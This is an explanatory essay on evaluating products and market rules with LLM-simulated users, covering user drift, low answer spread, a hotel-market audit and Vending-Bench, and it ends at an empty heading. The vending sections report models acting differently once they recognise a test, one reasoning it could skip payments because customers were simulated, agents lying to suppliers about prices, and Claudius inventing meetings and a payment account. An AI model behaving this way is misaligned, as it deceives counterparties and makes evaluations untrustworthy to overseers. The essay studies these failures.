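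The copies' F1 score of 0.9 out of 1 on the decision to buy is weak evidence that they behave like real shoppers, because every participant bought something and a program that always buys would score 1. F1 combines the share of the copies' purchases that matched a real purchase with the share of real purchases that the copies reproduced. The match in dialogue length is more informative. People sent an average of 1.9 messages per session, and the copies sent 2.1.

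The copies behaved differently from people within those conversations. They clicked on 1.9 recommended products per session, compared with 1.2 for people, and on six times as many suggested questions. Only 1.3% of copies chose the same product as their human counterpart. This figure is hard to interpret without a human baseline, because a person who repeated the task might also choose a different product. The copies also resembled one another more than people did. Although they looked at more products, 45% of their choices were duplicates, compared with 23% of people's.

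The copies rarely criticised anything, which may be the difference that matters most to a developer. They mostly praised Rufus as efficient and well organised, much like the overly cooperative customers on τ-bench. Among the human shoppers, one was annoyed that Rufus had got their gender wrong and shown them men's clothes, and others disliked seeing fewer options than in an ordinary search. The copies did rate their chosen products lower than people did, at about 4.0 out of 5 against 4.5, but a developer couldn't tell from the lower score what to fix.

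The paper also contradicts itself on a basic question. Its introduction reports that the copies preferred Rufus to ordinary search more strongly than people did, but its results section reports the opposite.

### When the treatment changes the customer

A language model has no equivalent of random assignment. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Intervention* that a model fills in whatever a shopper's profile leaves out by using everything in its prompt, including the version under test. The simulated shoppers can therefore differ between versions, which the paper calls user drift.

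In one example, a company compares two health-coaching agents using a simulated 30-year-old man as the user. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms and the other in general terms. To keep the conversation coherent, the model may simulate a serious athlete with the technical coach and a less active man with the general one. The two arms of the experiment would then contain different people despite their identical profiles.

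Suppose the coaches are equally good, and athletes are harder to please than other men. The percentages here are invented.

| | Satisfied with either coach | Share of real users | Share imagined with technical coach | Share imagined with general coach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious athletes | 50% | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Less active men | 80% | 80% | 30% | 90% |
| Overall satisfaction | | 74% | 59% | 77% |

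In a live test, both coaches would satisfy 74% of users. The simulation reports an 18-point advantage for the general coach, which comes entirely from the change in the mix of users. In symbols, a live test measures

Σ satisfaction(coach, type) × share(type, given the profile)

while the simulation measures

Σ satisfaction(coach, type) × share(type, given the profile and the coach)

More simulated users would only make the 18-point figure more precise. Showing both versions to the same profile doesn't help either, because the model can simulate a different person each time. User drift might therefore contribute to the exaggerated effects in Amazon's study, although Hut and Masoero did not test for it and their detailed profiles left the model fewer details to fill in.

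To detect drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated users about something the treatment could not have changed, such as their race or citizenship. Epidemiologists call this a negative control outcome. Lin and colleagues measure how much the answers differ between the arms with the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ × Σ |share giving an answer in one arm − share giving it in the other|

If the company asked the imagined men whether they had been athletes before meeting the coach, the distance would be ½ × (|0.7 − 0.1| + |0.3 − 0.9|), or 0.6. A value slightly above zero is not evidence of drift, because chance alone produces a distance of about 0.1 with 30 answers per arm to an evenly split yes-or-no question.

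Lin and colleagues tested six models on a political survey and on conversations in which an agent recommended a book or a film. The initial profiles gave only age and sex. In the conversations, the treatment was whether the agent discussed the book or film favourably or unfavourably. Most models drifted substantially. The two models that the researchers expected to be weakest at inferring hidden details hardly drifted in the film test, so better models may drift more.

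They address this by adding the missing traits to the profile. They ask the simulated users in both arms about a relevant trait, pick one of the pooled answers at random, add it to the profile used in both arms, and run the experiment again. They repeat this until the distance is small enough. Drift fell steadily in the survey and in many of the conversation tests, but hardly changed for GPT-OSS-20B in the conversations.

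In the survey, adding region, income, education and marital status made drift worse for several models, while questions about religion and the topic of the experiment reduced it. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) found, however, that fuller profiles made predictions of individuals' survey answers more accurate, with each addition helping less than the one before.

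Even a repair that makes the arms match each other does not make them match the real population. In the coaching example, pooling the answers removes the false 18-point gap but gives both arms 40% athletes, twice the real share. If the technical coach raised the share of satisfied athletes by 10 points and had no effect on anyone else, the simulation would show a 4-point gain instead of the true 2. The company would need its own records to correct the mix.

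Lin and colleagues also had no human participants, so they could not compare the adjusted effects with real responses to show that they were closer to the truth. Their evidence is that the estimated effects stopped changing as they added traits. Some of the negative controls are doubtful, since a leading statement at the start of a survey can change real people's answers to later political questions. Race and citizenship are safer controls, but they reveal drift only if they are related to the traits that shift.

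### The right effect with too little spread

Simulated people can reproduce a difference between two groups and still be too alike within each group. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) used 11 language models to repeat nine published experiments on business decisions. In one experiment, participants had to order stock before knowing how much customers would buy. People tend to order too little of high-profit products and too much of low-profit ones, and nine of the 11 models did the same.

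Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often reproduce the effects found in people. The two best models, both versions of Qwen, reproduced all the effects in seven of the nine experiments. Together, the 11 models succeeded in 54 of 99 cases. No model reproduced both effects in an experiment on queues, where customers may take a short wait as a sign of a poor product and a longer wait as a sign of a good one.

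The models' answers usually had the wrong spread even when the effect was right. In the stock experiment, people's orders covered a wide range, while those of four strong models, including GPT-4, clustered on a few values. Zhang and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount the answers in one set must move to match the other set. For Llama 70B, one of the best models, the difference in spread accounted for more than 70% of this distance in four of the nine experiments.

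Too little spread in simulated answers also makes an effect easier to "replicate". Zhang and colleagues counted an effect as replicated if it had the right direction and a p-value below 0.01, using as many simulated observations as in the human study. If simulated answers vary a quarter as much as human ones, the same difference between groups is four times as large in standard errors, as though the study had 16 times as many participants. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which simulated answers were all identical, which made it impossible to calculate effect sizes.

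An obvious remedy is to raise the temperature, so that the model chooses its words more randomly. Zhang and colleagues tested 144 settings, which combined nine temperatures from 0.5 to 4.0 with various limits on which words the model could choose. They ran more than four million interactions, all with the mid-sized model Qwen-32B. Higher temperatures generally spread the answers out and brought them closer to the human ones. The best settings reduced the distance from the human answers by 12% to 76%, depending on the experiment.

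But above a temperature of about 1.5, the model often failed to return usable numbers. Zhang and colleagues allowed three attempts per question and left incomplete runs out of the comparison. The best temperature also varied between experiments. They found it by comparing the output with human answers, so a company without such answers would not know which temperature to use.

Temperature adds randomness to each answer, but it doesn't create lasting differences between simulated customers. Suppose a tenth of real customers always refuse store credit and the rest always accept it. A simulation could match the 10% refusal rate if every simulated customer refused at random a tenth of the time. After ten offers, 10% of the real customers would have refused all ten, but almost none of the simulated customers would have.

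Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, measured such lasting differences in a repeated game where players could cooperate with their neighbours or exploit them. They compared nine models with people who had played the same game, and chose the model whose average was closest. On a grid where everyone had four neighbours, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average and the agents in 29%. The standard deviation between individuals was 17 points for people and 7 for agents. Randomly varying the agents' temperatures made little difference. On a network where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours, the two spreads were nearly equal, at 15 and 16 points, perhaps because the agents' situations differed more.

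### Averages and unusual customers

The missing spread matters more for some decisions than for others. Suppose real customers will wait an average of 10 minutes for support, with a standard deviation of 4 minutes, and simulated customers have the same average but only 40% of the spread, as on the grid. If both groups' patience is normally distributed, a two-minute queue would drive away about 23,000 of a million real customers, but probably none of a million simulated ones. A company could use the simulated average to describe typical patience, but it would need records of real customers to set a limit on waiting times, plan for large orders or look for people who find a new design confusing.

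Some averages also depend on unusual customers. A few big spenders can determine average revenue, for example, whereas every click counts equally. Hut and Masoero note that revenue can vary 10 to 100 times as much among high-value customers as among low-value ones, and recommend simulating more customers from the more variable groups. That reduces sampling error but helps only if the model can simulate those customers realistically.

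When a decision depends on average clicks or purchases, a simulation may help a company choose which of several large changes to test first. The company can check this against its own past tests, as long as it also compares the simulation with simple forecasts such as "always an improvement" and "no effect". It should also run live tests of some ideas that do poorly in the simulation. Otherwise, Hut and Masoero warn, the company could discard changes that benefit infrequent shoppers or other groups the model represents poorly, and it would never collect the data that could reveal the mistake.

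## A simulated hotel market whose result came from its set-up

A marketplace can also use simulation to choose its rules. If software agents do the buying and selling, it can simulate both sides and compare the market with and without a new rule. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, audited their own experiment of this kind. Their first version showed large benefits from two rules meant to protect hotel guests. The audit found that much of the benefit came from other differences between the two arms of the experiment.

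### The market and its two rules

Each simulated buyer has a profile, a set of parameters that the seller can't see. The profile sets how much the buyer values features such as breakfast, a view or late checkout, which features are essential, how urgent the trip is and the most the buyer will pay. It also sets the buyer's outside option, the value of the best alternative to booking this room. The seller asks two rounds of questions and then makes an offer. The same language model plays both roles, but the buyer's final choice follows a fixed rule, which is to accept the best available offer if it is at least as good as the outside option.

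The information rule blocks questions and answers about the buyer's budget, urgency and alternatives, while still allowing questions about what the buyer needs. The conduct rule lets the seller put only essential features in the basic package, so that the buyer can decline everything else. Zhu and Chang scored each sale from the assigned values, not from what the agents wrote:

buyer surplus = value − price − outside option

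seller profit = price − cost

welfare = value − cost − outside option

Welfare is the sum of the buyer's gain and the hotel's gain, and all three are zero if there is no sale. Suppose a room is worth 300 to a buyer and costs the hotel 180, and the buyer's outside option is worth 40. At a price of 220, the buyer and the hotel each gain 40. At 250, the buyer gains 10 and the hotel gains 70. Welfare is 80 either way, so a rule that only lowers the price moves money from the hotel to the buyer. To raise welfare, a rule has to save a sale that would have failed or change what the hotel sells, for example by removing a breakfast that costs 15 and is worth 5 to the buyer.

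The outside options are a weak point of the simulation. Zhu and Chang calculated each one by subtracting the alternative's price and a penalty for its lower quality from 150. The result was negative for 43 of the 60 buyers in the full set. A buyer with an outside option of −40 will accept a room that costs 30 more than it is worth, and the simulation counts avoiding the alternative as 40 units of welfare from the sale. Real travellers can often stay at home instead. The simulated market therefore makes sales easier to close and may overstate the welfare each one creates.

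### Two changes in one comparison

The first experiment used Qwen2.5, a family of models from 2024, in three sizes. Each size played 30 buyers once with both rules and once with neither. Average welfare per buyer was higher with the rules at every size, by 87.4, 35.0 and 28.8 units.

But the two arms also used different offer formats. Without the rules, the seller offered a single take-it-or-leave-it package at one price. With the rules, the seller listed a basic package and optional extras, and the program chose the best combination for the buyer. A guest who wanted a quiet room but not an expensive view might reject the single package but buy the room without the view when extras were optional. That sale would be counted as an effect of the rules, although the more flexible format alone may have saved it.

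Zhu and Chang reran the experiment with the same offer format and the same choice procedure in every arm, so that only the rules differed. They call this condition protocol isolation.

| Model size (parameters) | Effect of both rules, first version | Effect with the same format and choice procedure | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +87.4 | +7.2 | −8.1 to 23.8 |
| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 | −26.2 to −5.2 |
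| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 | −1.5 to 56.6 |

The effect almost disappeared for the smallest model and changed sign for the middle one. If a marketplace allows only fixed packages, the first comparison could still interest operators who are considering changing the format and adding the rules at the same time. But it can't show what the rules would achieve by themselves.

Zhu and Chang don't conclude that the rules do harm, partly because each buyer had only one run in each arm. But the intervals are based on the spread of results across the 30 buyers, so they already allow for the randomness of single runs. The loss with the 3-billion-parameter model is therefore probably real for that model and this kind of buyer. It is poor evidence about the rules in general, because there was no such loss with the other two model sizes.

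### Four buyers behind the average

The welfare gain of 23.8 units with the largest model seems to be the best remaining evidence for the rules, but oddly, it appeared only when the two rules were combined. Each rule alone slightly reduced welfare, by 3.5 and 8.4 units. The smaller models showed no similar benefit from combining the rules. Most of the gain came from extra sales, as the share of buyers who made a purchase rose from 77% to 90%, or from 23 to 27 of the 30 buyers.

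The four buyers with the largest gains improved by 251, 191, 270 and 204 units, an average of 229. Together they gained 916 units, more than the net gain of about 714 for all 30 buyers, because the other 26 lost about 8 units each on average.

Zhu and Chang repeated the conversations for these four buyers, with three new runs in each arm. The new effects were +83.7, −68.3, 0 and +135. Their average was 37.6, with a 95% interval from −34.2 to 109.3.

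Regression to the mean, called the winner's curse when researchers select the largest effects, would explain some of this fall. It also affected the τ-bench tasks grouped by their first runs. In the new runs, welfare for the same buyer under the same rules had a standard deviation of about 48 units. If the welfare of all 30 buyers had normally distributed noise of that size and the rules had no effect, the four largest "gains" would still average about 105 units.

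Differences between runs of the same buyer under the same rules made up half of the variation in the repeated test, even though Zhu and Chang had set the sampling temperature to only 0.2. The rules accounted for 4.9% of the variation, close to the 4.3% expected by chance in a table of that size if the rules had no effect.

The repeated test was too small to show whether the rules helped these buyers. Zhu and Chang estimate that the true effect would have needed to be about 181 units for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They also report a p-value of 0.50 from a statistical test that reverses the signs of the four buyers' effects in every possible combination. Four buyers give only 16 combinations, so the p-value could not have been lower than 0.125 even if all four had gained.

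The test also doesn't show that the original average gain of 23.8 was too high. Replacing the four original gains with the new ones would turn that average into a loss of about 2 units, but this would correct only the luckiest results and not the unluckiest. A fair repetition would include all 30 buyers, or some chosen before any results were seen. Zhu and Chang recommend choosing buyers in advance and running each at least three times, though adding new buyers, like adding new tasks, usually improves precision more than repeating runs.

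### Whether the seller seeks profit

The experiment was supposed to show how the rules affect self-interested sellers. To have construct validity, it needed a simulated seller that actually pursued profit, not just one whose prompt called it self-interested. Zhu and Chang tested this by changing the seller's instructions. If the seller is trying to make money, it should earn more when the instructions put more weight on profit.

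They tried three prompts with the largest model, using three buyers and two runs of each. The last column counts questions that could help the seller find out how much it can charge.

| Seller's instructions | Profit | Welfare | Probing questions per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with the rules | 25.8 | 92.2 | 0.17 |
| Act in your own interest | 57.5 | 103.2 | 0.17 |
| Stronger pressure for profit | 33.8 | 94.7 | 0.83 |

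The seller under pressure asked more probing questions than the ordinary self-interested seller but made less money, and its buyers kept more of the welfare. The model seems to have acted like a greedy seller without making a greedy seller's profit. But each average comes from only six conversations. If profit varies between runs about as much as welfare did in the repeated test, the 24-unit gap in profit could easily be due to chance.

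The models were also small and old, so better ones might pass the same check. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had GPT-5.1 play experts, such as mechanics or doctors, who know more than their customers about what treatment is needed. Experts tried to cheat customers when they could if they were given no objective or told to be self-interested. Instructions to care about fairness or about everyone's total benefit almost eliminated the cheating. This is clear evidence that the instructions changed how the agents behaved, which the hotel experiment lacked.

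Numerical incentives can also have a strong effect. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models. The prompts gave each agent a patience number, which set how much value it lost with each round of delay. These numbers accounted for 90% of the variation that the experimental design could explain in how buyers and sellers divided the gains.

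General instructions to bargain hard seem less dependable, even with newer models and real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees, following negotiating instructions the employees had given them in interviews. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from higher asking prices. Anthropic found no statistically significant benefit after accounting for those prices. The employees chose their own instructions, so this was not a randomised test of the prompt.

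An agent can also lose a sale by holding out for a better price. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, told agents to maximise profit in a market where six efficient trades were possible each round. GPT-5.4 agents kept improving their offers by a cent at a time and completed only 2.2 to 3.8 trades per round on average. They obtained 36% to 67% of the possible gains, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini reached 91% by the last round. Human traders in a classic 1962 experiment came closer to the predicted price than any of the models. A more capable model's behaviour as a seller therefore still needs to be checked.

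### Scripted sellers

Zhu and Chang also replaced the language model with two simple programs with known objectives. One examines every possible offer and chooses the most profitable. The other forces up to two extras into the package even though they cost the hotel more than they are worth to the guest. These programs serve as positive controls, which show whether an experiment can detect an effect known to be there.

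The table gives averages for all 60 buyers.

| Scripted seller | Welfare with no rules | Welfare with both rules | Change for buyers | Change for sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit | 169.1 | 144.6 | +44.0 | −68.5 |
| Forces wasteful extras | 125.9 | 144.6 | +44.0 | −25.3 |

The same rules lower welfare by 24.5 units with the first seller and raise it by 18.7 with the second. The profit-maximising seller can charge each buyer the most that buyer will pay, so it has reason to include breakfast only when it is worth more to the buyer than it costs to provide. Without rules, this seller keeps all the gains but also makes them as large as possible, so restricting its offers can only reduce the total.

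The second seller wastes money, and the rules prevent that waste. It also earns less than the first seller would, so a fully informed hotel that cared only about profit would not behave this way. Real hotels don't know each guest's values and may have other reasons to sell packages, but neither script represents these conditions.

Buyers gain 44.0 units in both cases. A researcher who measured only buyer surplus would judge both markets equally successful and miss that welfare had fallen in one. The scripts show that the scoring works and that the value of the rules depends on how sellers behave. They can't show which of the two scripted behaviors a seller built on a language model resembles.

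### Four conditions for a claim about a rule

Zhu and Chang turned these lessons into a "contract", a set of four conditions that a simulated market should meet before anyone uses it to judge a policy. An experiment is invalid if a known flaw in its design rules out the intended conclusion. It is inconclusive if the question makes sense but the evidence is too weak to answer it. Neither verdict means the policy has no effect.

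| Condition | What it requires | Verdict on the hotel market |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive validity | Agents respond to their stated goals | Inconclusive |
| Protocol isolation | The arms differ only in the policy under test | First version invalid, second version passes |
| Stochastic stability | The effect stands out from the noise between runs | Inconclusive |
| Complete accounting | Sales, buyer surplus, profit and welfare appear together | Passes |

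The first version therefore can't support a claim about the rules, and the second can't yet, because a simulation has to meet all the conditions.

The incentive condition is the most open to dispute. A marketplace may want to know how a rule will affect the particular agents its hotels already use, with their existing prompts. For that question, it doesn't matter whether the agents maximise profit, only how they behave. Zhu and Chang allow for this by letting researchers describe a role by its behaviour instead of calling it strategic. The conclusion is then narrower and may no longer hold when the hotels change their model or prompt.

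All four conditions concern the simulation itself. An experiment could meet them with buyers who resemble no real guests, so Zhu and Chang describe the contract as a minimum. The negative outside options would not violate any of the conditions, but they could inflate the value of the extra sales behind the largest model's result.

### Microsoft's larger marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a bigger simulation built at Microsoft, has some of the same gaps. Up to 100 customer agents deal with 300 business agents. The customers look for Mexican food or building contractors, and each wants one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. Their agents can search, ask businesses questions, receive proposals and pay. The researchers generated all the customers and businesses artificially.

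A purchase is worth twice the items' average price to the customer if it meets every requirement, and nothing otherwise. A customer whose meal costs $20 on average would gain $22 by buying it for $18, but would lose $18 if the restaurant lacked the required outdoor seating. The main measure, consumer welfare, is the total of these gains and losses. It leaves out businesses' profits, so a lower price counts as an improvement even though the business loses the same amount. Under Zhu and Chang's accounting condition, the measure can support a claim about customers but not about the market as a whole.

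Agents came close to the best possible result when the environment gave them the three most suitable businesses, but did worse when they had to search for themselves. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, consumer welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

In the best-known finding, agents accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for businesses that respond quickly. That range excludes their mildest case, in which GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 4.5 times as often as the third (60% against 13.3%). The percentages for this test are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 15 choices.

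It is also unclear how much taking the first offer harms customers. In a related test of search result order, the three businesses were identical. If they were identical in the proposal test too, taking the first offer was a sensible way to save time. To show that an offer's speed matters more to the agents than its quality, the researchers would need to have better offers arrive later and count how often the agents miss them.

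Bansal and colleagues ran each condition five times and compared the agents with random choice, the cheapest matching menu and the best possible purchases. These are useful checks within the simulation, and using two kinds of business somewhat reduces the risk that the result applies only to restaurants. But the researchers did not compare the agents with human customers or a working marketplace. Microsoft said in its *Magentic Marketplace* announcement that the set-up is "not intended to be definitive".

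Later work adds some of the missing controls. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, buyers based on four models negotiate with a seller that always runs on Gemini 3 Flash, so a difference between the buyers' scores can't come from a change of opponent. All four captured almost none of the available gains. The benchmark has no human buyers for comparison, so this result could mean that the agents negotiate badly or that the seller, which always opens with a price above the buyer's limit, is very hard to bargain with.

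*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tests models for sensitivity to option order before estimating how much price and quality affect their choices. Each of 28 models chooses between hotels, then chooses again with the order swapped. Kireyev excluded five models that picked the first hotel listed at least 88% of the time. The same test would show whether a marketplace's simulated buyers respond to the offers at all.

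Erlei and Meub went further and compared their simulated markets with published experiments on people. One rule let customers see which treatment the expert had given, so the expert could not charge for a more expensive one. Another let customers recognise experts who had treated them before. The effects of both rules were less stable among GPT-5.1 agents than among people, and often reversed. A marketplace that tested such a rule only on simulated agents could therefore reject one that would help human customers, or adopt one that would harm them.

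## A vending business in simulation and in a real office

Unlike the simulated hotel market, a simulated vending business can be compared with several real ones. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, published the simulation in February 2025. By the end of March, a Claude model was running a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office with similar instructions.

### The simulated machine

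*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a vending machine with twelve product slots and a $2 daily fee. The agent could search the web, send emails, and check its stock and money. It saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, so it also had tools for saving notes. A second agent filled the machine, collected the cash and set the prices. Each action took between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent couldn't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

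The agent looked for real wholesalers online and emailed them, but the emails never reached the companies. GPT-4o wrote the replies, using facts about each company from the web, and the goods arrived a few simulated days later.

The customers were a formula. For each product, GPT-4o chose three numbers: the base sales b, a reference price r and a price elasticity e, which sets how strongly sales respond to price. Backlund and Petersson describe the rest of the calculation in words. The simplest formula that fits their description is

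daily sales = b × [1 + e × (price − r)/r] × weekday × month × weather × variety + noise

The program rounds the result and keeps it between zero and the number of items in stock. The variety factor rewards a good range of products and cuts sales by up to half if there are too many. The paper doesn't give the values of the other factors or the size of the noise.

Suppose a drink has base sales of 8 cans a day, a reference price of $2 and an elasticity of −1.5. At $2.50, the price is 25% above the reference, so base sales are multiplied by 1 − 1.5 × 0.25, or 0.625, and the machine sells 5 cans. If a rainy Monday in February halves demand, it sells two or three.

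A buyer in this model can only buy or not buy. Unlike the simulated shoppers in product tests, these buyers are not language models, so they cannot ask for a discount, request a different product, offer to pay more or claim to have paid already. They also have no memory, so finding the machine empty one day does not keep them away the next.

### How much the runs differ

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average net worth, $2,218 over five runs. One person who did the same job for five hours ended with $844. But two of the Sonnet runs finished with no more than the $500 they started with, so the other three averaged about $3,370. Net worth also included unsold stock at cost price, and only one of the two best models' ten runs ended with more than $500 in cash.

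The failures often began with a small mistake about a delivery. An agent read that its goods would arrive on a certain day, tried to stock the machine that morning, before they had come, and got an error. It could have waited, but in one run Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and wrote to the FBI to report a cybercrime. It then refused to continue, saying the business was dead. That run ended with $476 and no sales.

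Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the simulation to a full year and scores agents only on their final bank balance. Suppliers may now overcharge, send the wrong goods, deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers can write to demand refunds. The table combines the benchmark's leaderboard with two later reports: Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), from September, and 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item from November.

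| Model | Average balance after one simulated year |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

The averages come from only five or six runs each, so small differences mean little. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over GPT-6 Astra is smaller than Astra's margin of error, and the two Claude Opus models with published margins of error are only $245 apart. The gap between Astra and the Claude models is more likely to be real.

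### Models that recognise the simulation

According to Andon Labs' account in 新智元, Claude Fable 5.2 recognized that it was in a test and recalled from the paper that every product has an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. This knowledge could be valuable because, if sales follow the formula above, an agent can work out the most profitable price from average sales at just two prices.

Fable 5.2 seems to have become suspicious. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as a test. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly, and paid 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of the low score to this caution, but the score still partly measures how the model reacts to being tested, and a real shop would not provoke that reaction.

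Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also affect its honesty. At a conference held by AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs showed a slide in which the earlier Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation.

Some of the simulated profit also depends on lies that might not work on real suppliers. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. A real wholesaler might know what its competitors charge or ask to see an invoice. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 also lied to suppliers, but had never caught GPT-6 Astra doing so. High scores therefore don't require lying, but the balance of a model that does lie may overstate what it could earn in a real business.

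### The shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first real shop, which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month under the name Claudius. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic employees were the customers and could message Claudius on Slack, a workplace chat service. Andon Labs restocked the fridge and, without telling Claudius, also played the wholesalers. The supplier emails were therefore still partly simulated, although the customers and their money were real.

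The shop lost money. Claudius gave discount codes to people who asked for them and let others use the codes to lower prices it had already quoted. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, it said it would end the discounts, then brought them back within days. It also gave away a tungsten cube. After employees began asking for metal cubes as a joke, it bought many and offered them below cost, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

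Claudius also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It kept selling Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff fridge where the same drink was free. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' fictional address. The next morning, it promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer and red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it sent many emails to Anthropic's security team. It recovered after inventing a meeting in which security explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode.

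### A more profitable second phase

Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), reports that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared by December. By then, the business had expanded to New York and London. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, ran it with better tools, including a web browser, a customer database and a stock list that showed what each item had cost. Claudius also had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer.

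Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive, and it cut discounts by about 80% and halved the number of free items. But it also approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so the shop may have improved despite this agent's decisions. A third agent, which designed and sold custom clothing and other branded goods, was more successful.

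We can't credit the improvement to any single change, because Anthropic altered the models, tools and instructions together. The customers, who were employees, had also grown tired of pushing for discounts. Those who kept trying could still fool the agents. One employee convinced Claudius that a colleague named Mihir had won an election for chief executive. Another proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for January, and the agents were willing until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

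Anthropic also let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* test the shop. Futurism reports that it started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The article contrasts this with a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, which beat its rivals on Vending-Bench 2. But that benchmark uses simulated buyers, so the score doesn't show that Opus 4.6 would have stayed solvent in the newsroom.

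### Other businesses run by agents

By August 2025, agents were running seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies and had made more than $14,000 in sales, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In April 2026, Andon Labs opened two businesses with human staff, a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco.

A Gemini agent called Mona managed the café. It arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, cites Associated Press figures showing that in its first weeks the café made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish used, and sometimes ordered bread too late for the day's sandwiches. Andon Labs suspected that it lost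 track of old orders once they dropped out of its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), published three days after Landymore's article, was much more favourable. A new café can attract customers while still spending heavily on setting up, so a few weeks of accounts cannot show whether it will make money.

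The San Francisco shop, Andon Market, had a manager called Luna that ran on Claude models. In August, Luna decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. Humans reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). A month later, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026) relayed a local reporter's account of a shop with no customers that was losing money fast.

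In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents choose and run their own online businesses with real money. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 lost money. Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 and no sales, so spending nothing would have produced a better result. Three days is too short to judge a business, but giving several models the same real job, with several attempts each, is a better design than running one shop.

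### Which failures the simulation could have shown

The table sorts the main failures in the real businesses by whether they could also happen in Vending-Bench.

| Failure in a real business | Could it happen in the simulation? |
|---|---|
| Forgetting past orders or its own rules | Yes |
| Buying stock that won't sell | Yes |
| Selling below cost | Yes, but not because customers asked for it |
| Losing track of what is real | Yes, it happened in the first version |
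| Giving discounts on request | No, though the second version has refund demands |
| Ignoring a $100 offer for a $15 product | No, buyers make no offers |
| Charging for a drink that is free nearby | No, the published formula has no nearby alternatives |
| Sending customers to a false payment account | No, payment needs no instructions from the agent |
| Believing a false election result | No, there are no colleagues |
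| Managing a late employee poorly | No, there are no employees |

The simulation could show failures of memory and record-keeping, but it excluded most failures that began with another person wanting something, which were much of the first office shop's trouble. The FBI episode was published before Claudius claimed to wear a blazer, so the simulation gave warning that a long-running agent could lose touch with its situation. It could not show how often this would happen in an office, where people could correct the agent but also confuse it.

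The second version covers more of the real problems because Andon Labs added difficulties it had met with its own machines. This makes the test more realistic, but its resemblance to those machines is not independent evidence that it would predict how agents perform in a new shop. When simulated customers demanded refunds, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 refused to give them, whereas the office agents were too generous to real customers. The simulation and the office used different models, so the simulation may not have caused this contrast. Even so, a developer who saw only the simulated refusals would have guarded against refused refunds rather than excessive generosity.

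### What limits the comparison

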